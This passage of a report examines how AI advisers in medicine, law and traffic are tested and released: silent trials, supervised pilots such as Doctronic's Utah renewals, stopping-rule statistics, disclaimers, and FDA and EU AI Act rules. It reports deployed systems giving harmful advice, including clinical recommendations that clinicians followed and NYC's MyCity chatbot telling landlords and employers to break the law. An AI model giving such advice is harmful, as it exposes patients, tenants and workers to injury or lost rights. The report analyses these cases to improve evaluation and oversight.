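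*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a silent mode that the Kenyan clinic operator Penda built into AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. The tool ran normally for one group of clinicians. For the other, it ran in the background and logged the alerts it would have shown, so Penda could compare similar situations with and without the advice. Penda's review found no case in which a recommendation had directly caused harm.

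A silent trial tests the adviser on real questions, which a test written in advance lacks, and the answers can't hurt anyone because they are hidden from the people who would use them. But the trial can't measure how people would act on the advice. It also suits single answers better than conversations, because a hidden adviser can't ask the patient or client a follow-up question.

**Limited supervised use** begins when the advice reaches people. The clearest recent example is Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic, although it covers prescription renewals, not open questions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that since January 2026 Doctronic's system has been able to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Healthesystems reports that physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients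 before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.

Fortune (2026) gives a different rule, under which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then 10% of later ones. With only 250 patients in all, there would be little more than one patient per drug. With 250 clean reviews in a category, the bound on that category's error rate would be 1.2%. Once doctors review only a random tenth of renewals, a repeated fault would have to occur 29 times before they had a 95% chance of seeing it.

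Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A disagreement does not always mean the system was wrong, but 9% is a lot for a system meant to work alone eventually. The pilot was still in its first phase at the time of the report. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state's AI office has started an independent review. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office also considered whether the system should have to consult the patient's existing medical record.

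The pilot has also caused a dispute over who should have approved it. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah say the program blindsided them.

Duke University's health system introduced Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patient records, in stages. According to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), a randomised trial in seven specialties ran from September to December 2025. Staff with Scout finished tasks faster, and their work was no less accurate or complete by the trial's standard. A security review and approval by an oversight committee followed, and all staff got access in July 2026. But a limited launch outside the trial had begun in September 2025, so some people used Scout in ordinary work before the trial produced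 results.

Supervision works only if the supervisor catches the errors. In the 16 Kenyan clinics, clinicians fully or partly followed the harmful recommendations in 59% of the cases where they occurred, or about 4.6% of all visits. A follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Still, a professional who approves hundreds of mostly good answers may be less likely to catch an error than an expert who grades a test.

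One alternative is to withhold the advice until a professional approves it. Mahdavi, Guu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE, Google's medical conversation system, that takes the patient's history and leaves the diagnosis and treatment plan for a physician to review later. They consider the approach promising, but they tested it only in simulated text consultations. They also caution that the setup probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

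**Stopping rules** set out in advance which events will end or pause a trial. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE talked to 100 patients before their appointments at a primary-care clinic. A physician watched every conversation live and could intervene under safety criteria written beforehand. The study concludes that such a system can be safe for most urgent-care complaints. That is a strong conclusion from 100 patients, because even with no safety failures among them, the true failure rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. None of the patients needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE handles an emergency safely.

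Before using a stopping rule, a developer can calculate how likely it is to stop an adviser with a given error rate. Suppose the rule is to stop the adviser at its first severe error in 250 supervised answers. The chance of stopping it is 92% if 1% of its answers contain a severe error, but only 22% if 0.1% do. Someone has to decide whether a 0.1% rate is acceptable, and if it is not, the supervised period must be longer.

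The FDA has asked whether it should accept less certainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a test before release covers one version and one group of patients, whereas monitoring continues when the supplier changes the underlying model. The argument is sound but incomplete, and Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper approvals. Monitoring finds an error only after someone has received the wrong advice, and reviewing occasional samples finds rare errors slowly. Accepting less certainty before release is therefore more reasonable for a tool that explains a road sign than for one that recommends doses.

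### What disclaimers can do

Language models now rarely warn that their medical answers may be wrong. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found a medical disclaimer in 26.3% of answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. For questions about medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. A teacher model that hardly ever writes disclaimers will produce training pairs without them, so a developer who wants a disclaimer should put it in the program that displays the answer.

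The paper recommends making disclaimers compulsory, but its figures measure how often they appear, not whether readers act on them. Compulsory disclaimers may have little effect, because a notice attached to every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. Readers who do check may also miss the error, as the laypeople in the MedHalu tests often did. A disclaimer that changes with the severity of the case, which the paper also suggests, could be more useful if the model can recognise a severe case.

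Adding a warning doesn't change the advice. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper takes the position that an instruction is still an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added to it.

### The MyCity chatbot

In 2023 New York City released a chatbot for business owners as part of its MyCity online services project. In 2024 two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it with questions about the law. As VICE recounts, the bot advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with Section 8 housing vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and told employers they could take a share of workers' tips. Both are illegal in the city. The journalists had in effect used targeted sampling, by asking about subjects where someone could lose a home or wages because of wrong advice.

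The bot already had a notice about incorrect or harmful content. THE CITY (2024) reported that after the investigation the city replaced it with a more prominent one, with instructions to check every answer and not to "use its responses as legal or professional advice." The bot stayed online and kept giving answers that encouraged illegal behaviour. The notice also conflicted with the bot's purpose, because people used it to find out what the rules were.

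Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems, but an audit by the New York City Comptroller (2025), published on December 30, still found inaccurate information and inconsistent responses. Zohran Mamdani became mayor two days later and decided to close the bot. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, while The Markup (2026) reported that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000. At the end of January his office had no date for taking it down, but VICE later reported that the city had discontinued it.

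The case is evidence about release decisions, not about generated training data. The reports describe a bot built on Microsoft's cloud platform and do not trace its errors to fine-tuning. Journalists found the unlawful advice by asking a modest number of questions, which the city could have asked before the launch. A rule to suspend the bot as soon as it advised someone to break the law would have taken it offline almost two years earlier.

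### Medical-device rules in the United States

As of December 2026, whether the FDA regulates a medical adviser depends largely on who uses it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains when the law does not treat such software as a medical device. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
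- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device. Under other policies, however, the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software, so it does not review every health chatbot.

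Software that gives professionals a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets the third condition. Software that gives a single recommendation normally does not, but the FDA says it will not enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's example is software that suggests a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

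The fourth condition comes close to legally requiring that advice be verifiable. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and validated the software and what data it relies on. Its lenient treatment also doesn't cover diagnostic recommendations based on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. An adviser that learned from generated question-answer pairs and cites nothing would probably have trouble meeting both expectations, even if most of its answers were right. This is an inference, since the guidance does not mention such training data.

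The August discussion paper has not changed these rules. The FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and comments closed on October 19. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. The Kenyan clinicians followed harmful advice at a high rate, which gives that argument some support.

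Sources disagree about whether any regulated device of this kind is already on sale. MedTech Dive reports that there is none, but Innolitics says the FDA cleared one, from UpDoc, in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as one that talks with the patient but follows a fixed protocol underneath, so the disagreement may be over what counts as generative AI.

### The European Union's AI Act

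The AI Act has stricter requirements on training data, but they do not apply yet. Under Article 10, the data used to train and test a high-risk system must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, including by disregarding or overriding its output. The Act sets no maximum error rate for training data, but a developer using generated pairs would need some evidence of their quality, and an expert audit is an obvious way to get it.

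These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment took effect on July 27. There are now two dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | December 2, 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, including medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

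A medical adviser falls into the later group if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. If a developer lawfully puts one on the market before that date, it can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. Fine-tuning it again on new data might count as such a change, but the amendment does not mention that case. The European Commission may also relax individual requirements where medical-device law already gives equal protection, and has until August 2, 2027 to specify where.

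Most legal and traffic advisers for the public probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III covers AI that helps courts research and apply the law, and AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. It does not list chatbots that explain tenancy law or the rules at a junction.

### Legal advice and engineering sign-off

In law and engineering, the main safeguard is that a licensed person is responsible for the work. American states reserve the practice of law for licensed lawyers, although they differ on where general information ends and legal advice begins. A developer can therefore break the law by releasing an adviser even if all its answers are correct. England and Wales let anyone give general legal advice and reserve only certain activities, such as conducting litigation.

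A lawyer who uses an adviser remains responsible for the result. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a proper basis. The judge in Mata v. Avianca relied on this rule when he fined the lawyers who had cited invented cases. The rule protects courts better than it protects the public, because it does not apply to someone who follows a chatbot's advice and never files anything.

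Only some traffic questions require a professional. A driver asking who has right of way doesn't need an engineer, but a city asking where to install a signal usually does, because American states license engineers and generally require the one in charge of a design to sign and seal it. Under those rules, an adviser can suggest a countermeasure for a dangerous junction, but the engineer who seals the plan must check the suggestion and take responsibility for it.
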